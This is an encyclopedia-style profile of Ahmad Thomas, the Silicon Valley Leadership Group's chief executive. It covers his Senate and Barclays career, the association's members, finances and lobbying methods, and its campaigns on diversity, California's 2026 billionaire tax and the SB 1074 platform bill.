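# Ahmad Thomas, CEO of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group

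## From Senate aide and banker to chief executive

Ahmad Thomas is an American business executive who has led the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG), an association of Bay Area employers, since 10 August 2020. Before that he spent about five years on the staff of Dianne Feinstein, then a US senator for California, and a decade at the bank Barclays, where he arranged borrowing for public bodies and non-profits.

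SVLG is a trade association, funded by its member companies to speak for them collectively. Much of this work is lobbying, which means trying to influence legislators' and officials' decisions, for instance by meeting them, testifying at hearings or filing a formal position on a bill. As chief executive, Thomas is SVLG's public voice, so what he says about a tax or an AI bill is normally the group's position and may not match his own.

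Most accounts of Thomas's career trace back to him or SVLG. The few details that can be checked against Senate pay records and bond documents are mostly accurate, though some are slightly inflated.

### Education and the Feinstein years

Thomas has a bachelor of science degree from Cornell University, a master's from the London School of Economics and an MBA from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, according to the Silicon Valley Leadership Group's official biography, *Ahmad Thomas*. Only the MBA has a firm date, 2018, late in Thomas's years at Barclays. The other two degrees came before the Senate job, which Thomas recalled starting as an intern in Feinstein's office out of graduate school, in a 2021 essay for Wharton Magazine.

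LegiStorm's *Former Sen. Dianne Feinstein (D-California)*, a compilation of official salary data, shows "Ahmad R. Thomas" joining her payroll on 30 May 2005 as a legislative correspondent, a junior post that consists largely of drafting replies to constituents. LegiStorm's next set of records lists him as a legislative assistant by October 2005. Legislative assistants follow a group of policy areas for a senator and advise on bills and votes. Thomas still had that title on his last day, 11 August 2010.

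That makes a little over five years, but Thomas says "nearly six" in the essay, probably because he counts the internship. Counting back from August 2010 would put the start of the internship around the end of 2004. Carl Guardino, his predecessor at SVLG, said in July 2020 that he had known Thomas for 16 years, which also fits that date.

SVLG describes Thomas as a "senior aide" and as Feinstein's lead adviser on finance and economic policy. In a statement on his appointment, Feinstein said she had known him since 2005, "when he served as my senior advisor for economics and business issues". That description is generous for 2005, when he spent part of the year answering letters, but looks fair for the later years. In the six months to March 2006 Thomas earned $20,625, the least of any legislative assistant who served the whole period. In the six months to March 2010 he earned $44,531, which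 tied him with two colleagues as the highest-paid legislative assistants, though still far below the legislative director and the chief of staff. LegiStorm warns that such payments can include bonuses, so they are only a rough guide to rank.

The work covered tax, financial services, critical infrastructure, the federal budget and labour, according to the Silicon Valley Leadership Group's (2020) announcement of his appointment. SVLG says Thomas also stood in for the senator at hundreds of meetings with cities, officials and company executives. He first dealt with SVLG in this job, on economic and tax questions. He later called the period the "most impactful (and hardest)" of his career.

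SVLG also credits him with helping to develop five bills that became law at the height of the Great Recession. It names one, the S.A.F.E. Mortgage Licensing Act, and describes another as standardising the foreclosure-prevention procedures of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. Two local news reports, San José Spotlight's *New face of Silicon Valley Leadership Group announced* and San Jose Inside's *Silicon Valley Leadership Group Names Ahmad Thomas as CEO*, also give the figure of five, but their wording is so close to the announcement that they add no separate evidence. His contribution to the bills is hard to check because the official record of a bill credits members of Congress, not their staff.

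The Secure and Fair Enforcement (S.A.F.E.) Act regulated people who sell mortgages. Licensing rules had varied from state to state, and a broker who lost a licence in one state could sometimes start again in another. Feinstein sponsored the bill in the Senate, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July 2008 as part of a larger housing law. It required loan originators, meaning people who take mortgage applications or negotiate terms for pay, to enter a nationwide registry under a permanent identifying number. Those working outside federally regulated banks also needed a state licence, which required a criminal background check, a written test and at least 20 hours of training, followed by further training every year.

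SVLG's claim that the Act "reformed" the industry's lending practices is a little broad, because the Act governed who could sell a loan but not the loan's terms. The timing does fit, since Thomas was a legislative assistant throughout the spring and summer of 2008, when the bill went through Congress.

### Municipal bonds at Barclays

Thomas then moved to Barclays to work in municipal finance, which raises money for states, cities, public agencies and some non-profits. A municipal bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can buy and trade. The issuer, such as a water district that needs a new treatment plant, promises to pay interest for a set number of years and then repay the principal. Investors usually owe no federal income tax on the interest, so they accept a lower rate, which saves the borrower money. A bank such as Barclays underwrites the bonds by helping to design the issue,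 buying the bonds from the issuer and selling them to investors.

Over the decade, Thomas led the Barclays teams that covered the state of California and the Silicon Valley region, and he ran the firm's public-sector work on "social impact" projects in 13 western states. He also sat on an eight-member global advisory board for the bank's Social Innovation Facility, which steered internal investment towards projects with social or environmental aims. In 2020, SVLG's announcement put the deals on which he was a lead banker at "nearly $15 billion", while the later biography says he managed "over $15 billion". He had left banking by then, so the difference is presumably rounding. SVLG gives no breakdown of either figure.

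Thomas studied for his Wharton degree while he was a vice president at Barclays, through the school's San Francisco executive programme for people who keep working while they study. In a February 2021 profile, Wharton reported that he wanted to combine his banking and public-sector experience and apply it to infrastructure finance. The Bond Buyer, the municipal market's trade newspaper, named him a "Rising Star" in 2018, the year he finished the degree.

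By the end of 2019 he was a director in public finance, and he led a bond deal for HealthRIGHT 360 that every later biography mentions. HealthRIGHT 360 is a San Francisco non-profit that provides medical care and addiction treatment to about 32,000 Californians a year, many of them homeless or recently out of prison. On 19 December 2019 HealthRIGHT 360 (2019) announced that it had raised $48.5 million through "social bonds" and $10.3 million through ordinary taxable bonds, with Barclays as lead underwriter.

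A charity cannot issue tax-exempt municipal bonds in its own name, so a public body has to issue them on its behalf. The California Municipal Finance Authority would issue the bonds and lend the proceeds to HealthRIGHT 360, according to the *Notice of Public Hearing* (2019) from the City of Escondido, where the charity also had properties. Federal tax law also requires elected officials in the places concerned to approve such an issue. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors approved a total of up to $65 million on 8 October 2019, by nine votes to none. Under its resolution, *Issuance of Bonds*, the city took on no debt and no duty to repay investors, who could look only to HealthRIGHT 360 for repayment.

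The same resolution sets ceilings on what the money could pay for in San Francisco:

| Use | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Repaying a 2016 Bank of America loan for the headquarters at 1563 Mission Street | $29.7 million |
| Repaying a 2016 Nonprofit Finance Fund loan for the same building | $8.8 million |
| Repaying a 2011 Bank of America loan for the same building and for repairs at treatment sites | $7.6 million |
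| Retiring 2004 bonds that had helped to fund treatment houses | $2.3 million |
| New renovations and equipment | $2.2 million |

So about 96% of the planned San Francisco money went to replacing old debt. Vitka Eisen, who ran HealthRIGHT 360, said the refinancing left the organisation in a much stronger financial position, able to keep its existing services and begin investing in more. The benefit came from better borrowing terms on buildings, most of which the charity was already using.

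This kind of refinancing can qualify for the "social" label. The *Social Bond Principles* (2020), voluntary guidelines from the International Capital Market Association, define a social bond as one whose proceeds go only to eligible social projects, new or existing, and expressly allow refinancing. Under the guidelines, issuers should also explain how they choose projects, track the money and report on its use. The label describes how the money will be used and gives investors no extra claim to repayment. HealthRIGHT 360 applied the label itself. It "determined" that its projects were social because they addressed addiction and homelessness, and said the designation was meant to "generally comport" with the guidelines.

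SVLG, Wharton and HealthRIGHT 360 have all called the deal a first, which is plausible only if the claim is limited to non-profit borrowers. California had sold $500 million of bonds to house homeless people a month earlier, and the State Treasurer's *California Sells Innovative Social Bonds to Assist the Homeless* (2019) already used the term. The narrower claim has some outside support. *Lead manager of the year, social bonds*, an awards page from the trade publication Environmental Finance, lists HealthRIGHT 360 as social project bond of the year and as the first non-profit to issue a social bond in the US municipal market. This is not proof, because an award notice doesn't show that anyone checked every earlier issue. Thomas was on HealthRIGHT 360's board by July 2020, though it is unclear whether his tie to the client began before the deal.

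### The 2020 appointment

Guardino had run SVLG for 23 years when he announced in January 2020 that he was leaving. In June he said he would join Bloom Energy, a fuel-cell maker, as head of government affairs and policy. SVLG named Thomas as his successor on 23 July, and Thomas started on 10 August, almost exactly ten years after his last day on the Senate payroll. Accounts that give the year as 2019 are wrong, because he was still speaking for Barclays that December.

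Thomas became the fourth chief executive in the association's 43 years and the first African American in the post. Stephen Milligan, who chaired the board, said he brought "both the vision and the legislative and business experience" that SVLG needed. Jed York, the incoming chair, emphasized Thomas's understanding of Bay Area workers' and residents' concerns about housing costs, economic dislocation and racial disparities in the technology industry. Such praise is routine in a press release, but Thomas's experience did suit the job unusually well. SVLG lobbies governments and campaigns for public works, and he had worked on legislation for a senator and then on financing infrastructure.

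His first priorities drew on both jobs. Thomas wanted to tackle shortfalls in transport funding and to renew SVLG's work with community colleges, so that students on two-year degrees could move into good technology jobs. He also wanted to use members' investments to support more than $1 billion a year of affordable housing, renewable energy and "social impact" infrastructure. (San Jose Inside reported this as $1 billion for affordable housing, omitting the other two purposes and the fact that the figure was annual.) The target was ambitious, equivalent to about 17 deals a year the size of HealthRIGHT 360's.

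Race was the other theme. Thomas took over less than three months after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and SVLG said he would build "the most effective racial justice and equity platform in the nation". That meant helping member companies find and hire more people from underrepresented minorities, and working out how to fund more Black-owned and Latino-owned start-ups. The hiring effort soon grew into a pledge on diversity in company leadership.

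The list had shifted somewhat by early 2021, when Thomas spoke to Ono for *Forward Thinker*, an interview series from the non-profit California Forward. SVLG's main issues were climate change, racial justice, infrastructure and economic competitiveness, and Thomas was also thinking about how members could help distribute Covid-19 vaccines. The community-college work, in which 80% of participants were students of colour, now came under racial equity.

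When he was appointed, Thomas named two pressures that called for industry-wide action, the pandemic's economic damage and a reckoning with systemic racism. Seven months later, Wharton printed almost the same statement with a third pressure added between those two, "an inflection point around business competitiveness in California".

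## How the association works and whom it represents

SVLG began as a club for manufacturers. In the summer of 1977 David Packard, the co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, hosted a lunch in Palo Alto for 32 other local figures, where they discussed the energy crisis, education and where to find future workers. All 33 joined a new association on 18 July, according to the timeline in SVLG's *Accomplishments*, and it became a legal entity on 5 January 1978. SVLG's pages therefore give both 1977 and 1978 as its founding date.

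The group was first called the Santa Clara County Manufacturing Group. By 1992 it was the Santa Clara Valley Manufacturing Group, it later became the Silicon Valley Manufacturing Group, and it took its present name sometime between 2003 and 2005. Its founders cared most about traffic, housing and energy. On traffic, the group repeatedly campaigned for higher taxes, which business lobbies tend to avoid doing. It led the Santa Clara County campaign for a nine-cent rise in the state fuel tax in 1990, and in 2000 it co-led the campaign for a 30-year sales tax to extend the BART rail system to Silicon Valley.

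### The members

SVLG draws its members from five counties, running from Santa Cruz in the south to San Francisco. Most are technology companies, according to SVLG's *About Us*, and the rest include financial firms, healthcare providers, universities and non-profits. SVLG now gives the total only as "hundreds". Older descriptions are more exact. The Washington Times' *Silicon Valley Leadership Group*, which reprints Wikipedia, puts the total at "more than 340" employers, CSforALL's *Silicon Valley Leadership Group* at "more than 360", and Berkeley Lab's *Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG)* at "more than 390". These descriptions are undated, so it is unclear from them whether the membership has grown or shrunk.

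Among the technology members, Google, Meta, IBM, Adobe, SAP and Zoom have people on the board. The membership list on SVLG's website in November 2025 included Cisco, ServiceNow, Synopsys and Cadence. It also included many members outside technology, such as Stanford University, San José State, San Francisco State and several community college districts. Shell Energy North America, Cargill Salt, Coca-Cola, two water companies and three professional sports teams were on the list too.

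SVLG's members include the San Francisco Chronicle and two local business papers. The Chronicle and Bay Area News Group, which publishes The Mercury News, both have seats on the board. San José Spotlight's *Board of Directors* lists Thomas as vice chair of the local non-profit news site. These ties don't prove that any outlet has softened its coverage, but they are relevant when a local article praises SVLG.

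### "One of every three" jobs

SVLG ends its press releases by claiming that its members provide "nearly one of every three private sector jobs in Silicon Valley", without explaining how it calculated the figure. To check the claim, a reader would need to know which area SVLG counted as Silicon Valley, which year the figure covers, and whether it includes only local staff or each company's whole workforce. The area matters because SVLG's own territory covers five counties, while many people use "Silicon Valley" for a much smaller area. Public universities and community colleges can't contribute to the total, because their jobs are not in the private sector.

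The fraction also never seems to change. It appears in nearly the same words beside each of the three older membership counts, and again in September 2026. If SVLG recalculated it regularly, it would probably have moved a little, so staff more likely copy it from one document to the next. The claim could still be true, given how many people Google, Cisco and Kaiser Permanente employ. But it counts the members' employees, who have no vote in the association, so it doesn't mean that SVLG speaks for a third of the region's workers.

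An older claim, that members "contribute more than $3 trillion to the worldwide economy", is weaker. Berkeley Lab publishes it without explaining what the figure measures. It can't plausibly be the members' Bay Area output, because all of California produces only about $4 trillion a year. It might be their combined worldwide sales or their stock market value, two very different measures. SVLG's 2026 press releases no longer give the figure.

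### The board and the new foundation

SVLG's full board has about 40 people, most of whom work for member organisations. SVLG's *Board Leadership* lists eight people on a smaller executive board, which works more closely with Thomas. Technology companies hold only about a dozen of the full board's seats, so they are less dominant there than in the membership SVLG describes. Many of the other seats belong to hospitals, health insurers, banks, accounting firms, four universities and colleges, and PG&E, the region's gas and electricity utility. Among developers of the largest AI models, Google and Meta have seats, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not.

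That list predates the latest change of chair. Jed York, of the San Francisco 49ers, had been chair since about the time Thomas arrived. The executive board unanimously chose Tarkan Maner to succeed him on 11 August 2026, and the full board ratified the choice on 3 September, according to SVLG's *Silicon Valley Leadership Group Names Tarkan Maner Chair of Board of Directors* (2026). Maner is president of the software company Nutanix and was already a board member. SVLG says it now wants to recruit "the next generation of AI leaders", as well as investors and the technology companies they own.

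Governor Gavin Newsom, two members of Congress, two state legislators and San José's mayor, Matt Mahan, provided welcoming statements for the announcement. SVLG lobbies these officials. Its tax filings for 2015 to 2019, collected in ProPublica's *The Silicon Valley Leadership Group*, also list Mahan as a director. Such close ties are normal for a trade association and are part of what members pay for. On *Member Impact*, a page for prospective members, SVLG promises "exclusive access" and relationships with officials.

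Maner also chairs the California Innovation Foundation, which SVLG launched on 28 August (SVLG, 2026). Thomas runs it day to day as chief executive, and SVLG's executive board governs it. SVLG's member companies and directors have pledged its initial funding. The foundation will pay for research, education and training. Its first major job is to represent employers in the Bay Area K-16 Collaborative, a network of schools, colleges and universities that tries to get more students into well-paid careers.

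The two bodies have the same leaders, including Thomas, but different tax statuses. SVLG is a "business league" under section 501(c)(6) of the federal tax code. It pays no income tax on its dues and may lobby without limit, but gifts to it don't count as charitable donations. The foundation is a charity under section 501(c)(3), so donors can deduct their gifts, but it may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not support candidates. A company can therefore pay dues to SVLG for its lobbying and make a deductible gift to the foundation for training.

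An earlier SVLG charity, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group Foundation, received its tax exemption in 2002, according to Granted AI's *Silicon Valley Leadership Group Foundation*, and for years it put on a Thanksgiving charity run. SVLG did not mention the foundation when announcing its new charity.

### Money and staff

SVLG shrank sharply in Thomas's first years and has only recently stopped losing money, according to its tax filings. The table's figures up to 2023 come from ProPublica and those for 2024 from Siviq's *The Silicon Valley Leadership Group*, both of which compile non-profit tax data.

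| Year | Revenue | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end | Chief executive's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6.01 million | +$0.33 million | $2.81 million | $890,000 (Guardino) |
| 2020 | $5.93 million | −$0.19 million | $2.57 million | $953,000 (Guardino); $338,000 (Thomas, from August) |
| 2021 | $5.46 million | −$0.84 million | $1.72 million | $808,000 (Thomas) |
| 2022 | $3.93 million | −$2.17 million | −$0.45 million | $810,000 (Thomas) |
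| 2023 | $4.06 million | −$0.64 million | −$1.09 million | $656,000 (Thomas) |
| 2024 | $4.22 million | +$0.24 million | −$0.85 million | $565,000 (Thomas) |

The four deficits add up to about $3.8 million, more than SVLG's entire reserves at the end of 2019. SVLG returned to surplus mainly by cutting costs, with spending down 15% in 2024. Thomas's pay fell 30% between 2022 and 2024, though Siviq still ranks it above that of the top officer at 97% of similar non-profits. His pay was 13% of SVLG's revenue in 2024, slightly less than Guardino's share in 2019. The number of employees fell from 25 in 2023 to 17 in 2024. In September 2026, the staff list had 16 people, including Thomas but not counting two outside accountants.

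About two-thirds of SVLG's lost revenue between 2019 and 2024 came from contributions and grants, which fell from $1.2 million to nothing. The group reports nearly all of its income as "program service revenue", which presumably covers dues and event sponsorship. That revenue fell only from $4.6 million to $4.2 million, so members probably didn't leave in large numbers. The filings don't explain why the contributions and grants stopped.

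SVLG has four membership tiers and bases dues on a company's worldwide revenue, size and presence in the region, but it does not publish the amounts. If all program revenue in 2024 had come from dues, and SVLG had between 340 and 390 members, the average would have been $11,000 to $12,000. The real average is probably lower, because some of that money must have come from sponsors. Large companies presumably pay far more than small ones, but no public document shows how much SVLG depends on Google or any other single member.

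Lobbying costs are even harder to determine. SVLG reported $81,885 of "nondeductible lobbying and political cost" to the IRS for 2024. Companies can normally deduct trade association dues as a business expense, but not the share that pays for lobbying, so associations must calculate that share. The reported amount is about 2% of SVLG's spending and less than it paid any of its four highest-paid employees after Thomas. It probably excludes much of what an outsider would call lobbying, such as research, events, press work and the time staff spend with members.

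Under Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) rules, organisations that employ lobbyists in California must file quarterly reports of their lobbying payments with the state. The federal figure cannot replace these reports because California and the federal government define lobbying differently.

### From a member's complaint to a position on a bill

A position usually starts with a company that thinks a bill will cost it money or hinder its business. The company can raise the bill with SVLG's staff, or in a committee or working group. SVLG also groups companies from the same industry into small "pods" that meet officials together, according to SVLG's *Advocacy*. Staff then have to find out whether other members agree and whether the bill matters enough to spend time on. Someone must also settle the wording of the position, since a bill that hurts a software company may suit a hospital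 or a utility.

SVLG doesn't publish a rule on who approves its position on an ordinary bill, or what happens when members disagree. Its timeline does record board votes on some major ballot measures, such as the 1990 fuel tax and a 1994 county library measure. In its 2024 tax filing, SVLG said that "members" approve the board's decisions, but it reported 54 members, exactly the number of voting directors. Those members are probably the directors themselves, so the filing isn't evidence that the hundreds of companies paying dues get a vote.

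Once SVLG has decided its position on a bill, it can register that position by sending a letter to the legislative committee that is about to hear the bill. The committee's staff normally list the position in their published analysis. A group registers "oppose" to ask legislators to vote the bill down, or "oppose unless amended" if it opposes the bill as written but will drop its opposition if the bill's author makes the changes it asks for. The difference matters when judging a lobbying record, because a group that wants one clause removed may be content with the rest of the law.

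CalMatters' *Silicon Valley Leadership Group*, the easiest public record of these positions to use, doesn't show that difference. It uses committee letters and testimony to list SVLG's last recorded position on 56 bills, but marks each one only as "support" or "against". The record also has a gap between 2018 and 2023, which includes Thomas's first two years. Among recent bills, SVLG supported SB 895, on bonds to fund scientific research, and opposed SB 1246, on autonomous vehicles. It sent a lobbyist to testify on both in April 2026.

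Besides writing its own letters, SVLG sometimes sponsors a bill, which in California means working with a legislator on a proposal from the start. It co-sponsored a housing bill, signed by the governor, that sped up permits for projects that already had planning approval. At other times it joins or leads a coalition, in which several groups sign the same letter and divide up the meetings.

In 2023, SVLG opposed AB 316, a bill on driverless lorries that would have required a human operator in every autonomous vehicle weighing more than 10,001 pounds. By its own account in Cause IQ's *The Silicon Valley Leadership Group*, it led a statewide coalition against the bill, met the office of every member of both houses and spoke to the governor's administration. Newsom vetoed the bill, and SVLG counted this among its "key victories". Several groups had pressed for a veto, however, and there is no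 way to tell how much SVLG's meetings mattered.

SVLG also takes members to Sacramento for its annual Advocacy Day, held on 13 May in 2026, where they attend briefings and meetings with legislators and officials, followed by a reception. Engineers and executives can add to a professional lobbyist's explanation of a bill by telling legislators how it would affect a particular product or factory. SVLG also holds smaller meetings in legislators' home districts, often at a member's offices.

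SVLG's quickest tool is a public statement from Thomas, aimed at reporters and legislators' offices. It requires no hearing and can come long before SVLG registers a position with a committee. For example, SVLG issued a statement against SB 1074, a bill to restrict the largest technology companies, the day it was introduced.

Outsiders can read SVLG's letters, watch its testimony and look up its registered positions, but they can't find out which member asked for a position, who objected or what SVLG's staff said in private meetings. For example, PG&E has a seat on the board and may have had an interest in SB 254, an energy bill that SVLG supported, but this doesn't show that PG&E asked for that support. Similarly, a university can be a member without agreeing with SVLG about driverless lorries.

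SVLG's claims to its members about its results are also hard to check. In its *2025 Select Member Snapshot* (2026), a two-page pitch for the following year's dues, SVLG took credit for "blocking measures that threatened innovation" in AI but didn't name any of the bills.

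## Campaigns on diversity, taxes and competition

Outside AI, SVLG's most visible early campaign under Thomas was about diversity in the leadership of technology companies. More recently, its most visible campaigns have opposed a tax on billionaires and a bill to restrain the largest online platforms.

### The 25x25 pledge

SVLG launched the 25x25 pledge on 11 January 2021, five months after Thomas became CEO. Companies that signed pledged that by 2025 they would either have people from underrepresented groups in at least 25% of their leadership posts or increase the number of such leaders by at least 25%. The groups were "persons of color/women", according to SVLG's *Silicon Valley Leadership Group Sets Standard with 25×25 Program* (2021).

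These targets could be far apart for a company that started from a low base. Suppose a company had 100 leaders, 8 of them from underrepresented groups. Under the first option it would need 25 such leaders, but under the second it would need only 10, a 25% increase, which it could reach with two promotions.

Neither SVLG's text of the pledge nor Wharton's summary limits the second option to companies already at 25%. The Mercury News described it as open only to those companies, which would have made it the more demanding choice, since a company with 25 such leaders among 100 would have had to reach 32.

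Signatories also promised to publish diversity data and report their progress every year, to train staff in inclusion and unconscious bias, and to put 25% more resources into supporting underrepresented groups and recruiting from them. SVLG mentioned no penalty for falling short.

Thomas presented all this as good business. The launch announcement cited a McKinsey finding that companies with ethnically diverse executive teams were 36% more likely to have above-average profits. That correlation could partly reflect profitable companies having more money to spend on recruitment. Besides the voluntary pledge, SVLG had backed a bill requiring public companies based in California to appoint directors from underrepresented communities. Jed York, then its chair, said it was the only prominent business organisation to do so.

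SVLG names four signatories: Twitter, Western Digital, Lumentum and Zoom, whose founder was vice chair of SVLG's board. Twitter signed in February 2021. NBC Bay Area reported that women then made up 38.2% of its global leadership and that about 13% of its leaders were Black, Latino, Indigenous or multiracial. If women alone counted towards the 25%, as SVLG's definition suggests, Twitter had met the first target before it signed. Twitter set itself harder goals, aiming for women to hold at least 41% of global leadership roles and underrepresented minorities at least 25% of US executive posts.

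It is unclear how many signatories met their targets. SVLG and its partner, the Bay Area Council, planned to showcase companies' progress at a yearly summit. SVLG's *25x25 Events and Updates* gives no results, and its latest news item dates from February 2021. Individual companies may have published their figures elsewhere, such as in their diversity reports.

The pledge was one of several SVLG diversity projects, including a partnership with historically Black colleges. *Silicon Valley Leadership Group Announces Four New Inclusion and Belonging Initiatives*, by Nguyen, announced more work on diverse leadership.

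### From inclusion to competitiveness

In January 2024 SVLG's three policy centres were Innovation & Technology, Sustainable Growth, and Inclusion & Belonging. When SVLG launched them, it described "a bold DEI agenda" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as a "business imperative". By September 2026 the centres were Technology & Innovation, Business Competitiveness, and Civic Impact.

SVLG says its current agenda, "Future Forward", focuses on "economic growth, innovation and inclusive opportunity", and that the region's top executives shaped it. This description doesn't explain why SVLG dropped the two older centres. Some of the earlier work continued. SVLG still promises a more equitable and inclusive future in its mission statement. In 2025, it expanded a consortium for leaders of employee resource groups (staff networks often based on a shared background) to more than 300 people.

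The competitiveness centre has a task force on tax policy, according to SVLG's *Business Competitiveness*, and helps run a coalition that wants faster permits and more reliable electricity for data centres. In 2026 SVLG promoted a bill to make the state's CalCompetes tax credits refundable in industries such as semiconductors, quantum computing and fusion energy. A company can normally use a tax credit only to reduce the tax it owes, but a refundable credit pays out the unused part in cash, which helps young companies that have no profits to tax.

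SVLG says it "advanced" SB 79, a 2025 bill to allow more apartment buildings near public transport, but doesn't say how. It also says it helped to pass Measure A, a sales tax increase that Santa Clara County voters approved in November 2025 to support public hospitals and other services. SVLG called the measure a "high-ROI investment" in the region's economic future, so it didn't object to new taxes in general, even for healthcare. Unlike the sales tax, which everyone who shops in the county pays, the next healthcare tax on the ballot would have applied to a few hundred people.

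### The billionaire tax

A healthcare union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, proposed a one-time 5% tax on anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in California on 1 January 2026. The union wanted to replace federal money that Congress had cut from health services for people on low incomes. Blood and Liedtke (2026) explained in *‘You are really playing with fire with this one’* that, unlike an income tax, this tax would have applied to what people owned, including stocks, businesses, art and intellectual property. Someone could therefore have owed tax on shares without selling any.

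A person worth $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million, according to *Meet the venture capital and crypto billionaires quietly bankrolling the fight* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Experts expected the tax to raise about $100 billion over five years from roughly 250 people. Healthcare would get 90% of the money, and food assistance and education would get the rest.

The measure qualified for the ballot in June 2026 and became Proposition 40. That month, Thomas argued against it in *The ‘billionaire tax’ would hurt those it is supposed to help*, published in the California Post. He agreed with its supporters that housing, childcare and healthcare had become too expensive for many families. He objected mainly that, because the tax targeted "highly mobile capital", it would drive away investment and talent and make the problem worse.

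As evidence, he cited the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, which expected the tax to raise money in the short term but then to reduce income tax revenue by "hundreds of millions of dollars or more per year". That loss is small compared with the expected proceeds. At $500 million a year, it would take 200 years to reach $100 billion. Thomas's argument therefore depends on much larger losses, or on wider damage to jobs and investment. He wrote that "early signals" showed the proposal was already slowing job creation, but he gave no figures.

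By June, a billionaire could no longer avoid the tax by moving away, because the residency date had passed. Some had acted earlier: Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, cut official ties with California in 2025, and Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were reportedly moving assets to Florida by January. Others might still have left for fear of a second tax, and founders might have started their next companies elsewhere. California is vulnerable to such departures because the top 1% of earners pay nearly half of its personal income tax.

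Thomas also pointed out that candidates for governor from both parties were sceptical. Shortly before the measure qualified, the union had offered to cut the rate to 2% in return for Governor Newsom's support. Newsom's office refused, and Thomas called the reduced version "still fatally flawed".

He proposed three alternatives:

- The state should speed up permits, partly by using AI, and reward companies that create jobs and invest in research.
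- It should draw private money into housing through tax-advantaged investments and funds shared with government.
- Employers should lead more training as AI changes people's jobs.

These ideas address the cost of living and economic growth, but none would directly replace the lost healthcare money, as the tax was meant to.

The union thought opponents were exaggerating the risk of an exodus. Suzanne Jimenez, its chief of staff, said the tax would keep emergency rooms open and hospitals staffed. The economist Emmanuel Saez, who co-wrote an expert report on the measure, argued that the people it would tax had built their fortunes in California and could afford a one-time tax, especially if they spread out the payments.

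Technology leaders who opposed the tax raised different objections. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, feared that entrepreneurs would start companies elsewhere, though he accepted that even critics might find the cause "very worthy". The investor Mark Cuban worried about founders with billions in shares but little cash. Saez answered that they could defer the tax and pay 5% of whatever they later took out of the business, and would owe nothing if the company failed. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who backed the tax, added that most billionaires were not short of cash. These replies to Cuban were fairly strong, but they didn't address Levie's concern, since a founder who expects to succeed may still prefer a state without the tax.

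In August, the measure led by 48% to 41% among likely voters in a University of California, Berkeley poll (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *California's billionaires just poured $40 million into blocking a wealth tax*). The California Democratic Party endorsed it that month, although Newsom and the party's candidate for governor, Xavier Becerra, opposed it.

Voters rejected Proposition 40 in November, by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count reported on 9 November. Billionaires had spent $378 million to defeat it, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026), and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The $378 million was about 90 times SVLG's 2024 revenue. Thomas's op-ed was a very small part of a campaign that the governor and the California Teachers Association also supported.

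Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, a countermeasure that technology billionaires had put on the ballot. It bans new taxes on personal property such as business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). Legislators can't override the ban, so a future wealth tax would need another statewide vote. The union has said it plans to try again in 2028.

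In the same election, Californians indefinitely extended a higher tax rate on individual incomes above $371,000, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), so voters did not reject all taxes on the rich.

### SB 1074 and the largest platforms

The fight over SB 1074 split the technology industry more openly. State senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote the AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53, announced it on 18 March 2026. The bill dealt with companies that run an online marketplace, app store or search engine and also sell their own products there. It covered platforms with at least 100 million monthly US users whose owners had a market value of at least $1 trillion. That probably meant Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1074 (Wiener)* (2026). Google and Meta both have seats on SVLG's board.

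The bill banned "self-preferencing", which means a platform treating its own products better than comparable ones from businesses that use the platform. For example, a platform could not push its own products up the search rankings or use a seller's private sales data to develop a rival product. It also could not stop outside developers from using the same technical features as its own products, or prevent customers from taking their data elsewhere. Similar rules covered AI summaries and shopping assistants.

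A company could defend itself by proving that its conduct was necessary for competition and that the benefits clearly outweighed the harm in the same market. Prosecutors and any person or business harmed by the conduct could sue. Successful plaintiffs could recover three times their losses, and violations could also be crimes.

Thomas responded the same day in *Statement from SVLG CEO Ahmad Thomas on SB 1074*, urging legislators to halt the bill. He said it would limit the free, integrated tools that many small businesses use to build products and reach customers. He also said it would restrict some ways of selling a start-up to a larger company, slow investment and drive innovation out of California.

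The point about integrated tools has some merit. Supporters and opponents agreed that the bill would change how most people experience the internet, especially users of Apple and Google products. For example, Google shows its own restaurant recommendations in its search results. Some people find that convenient, but it also makes users less likely to scroll down to a competitor such as Yelp.

His point about start-up sales is harder to match to the bill. The amended text of 6 April, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1074* (2026), has no clause on acquisitions. Thomas may have meant that the bill could affect sales indirectly, because a platform might pay less for a start-up if it could no longer give the start-up's product a prominent place.

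On 7 April SVLG joined a California Chamber of Commerce coalition letter that listed Thomas and opposed the bill outright. CalChamber (2026) argued that terms such as "manipulate" and "exploit" were too vague, and that the threat of lawsuits would push companies to settle weak claims. It also objected that platforms would have to prove their own conduct lawful.

The letter added that the California Law Revision Commission, which advises the Legislature, had rejected special antitrust rules for technology companies. It had, but it also found a gap in the law. California's main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, covers companies that act together but generally not a company acting alone. The commission wanted to close the gap for every industry, and a separate bill, AB 1776, would do so.

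The advocacy group Economic Security California Action and the start-up investor Y Combinator sponsored SB 1074. They argued that young companies can't compete fairly when the owner of the marketplace buries their products. Economic Security California Action wrote in *New Bill Would Ban Self-Preferencing by Trillion Dollar Big Tech Companies* (2026) that "owning the stadium doesn't mean that you get to rig the game". Yelp and the search company DuckDuckGo agreed. In *The BASED Act Sparks Broad Support From Tech Leaders*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, a co-founder of AltStore, an alternative to Apple's app store, said that its European store existed only because EU law had forced Apple to allow it.

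More than 275 organisations and businesses, many of them start-ups, supported the bill, while 29 opposed it, including SVLG and Google. These numbers are a poor measure of each side's influence, but the support of many companies in the "broader innovation ecosystem" weakens Thomas's suggestion that the bill threatened that ecosystem.

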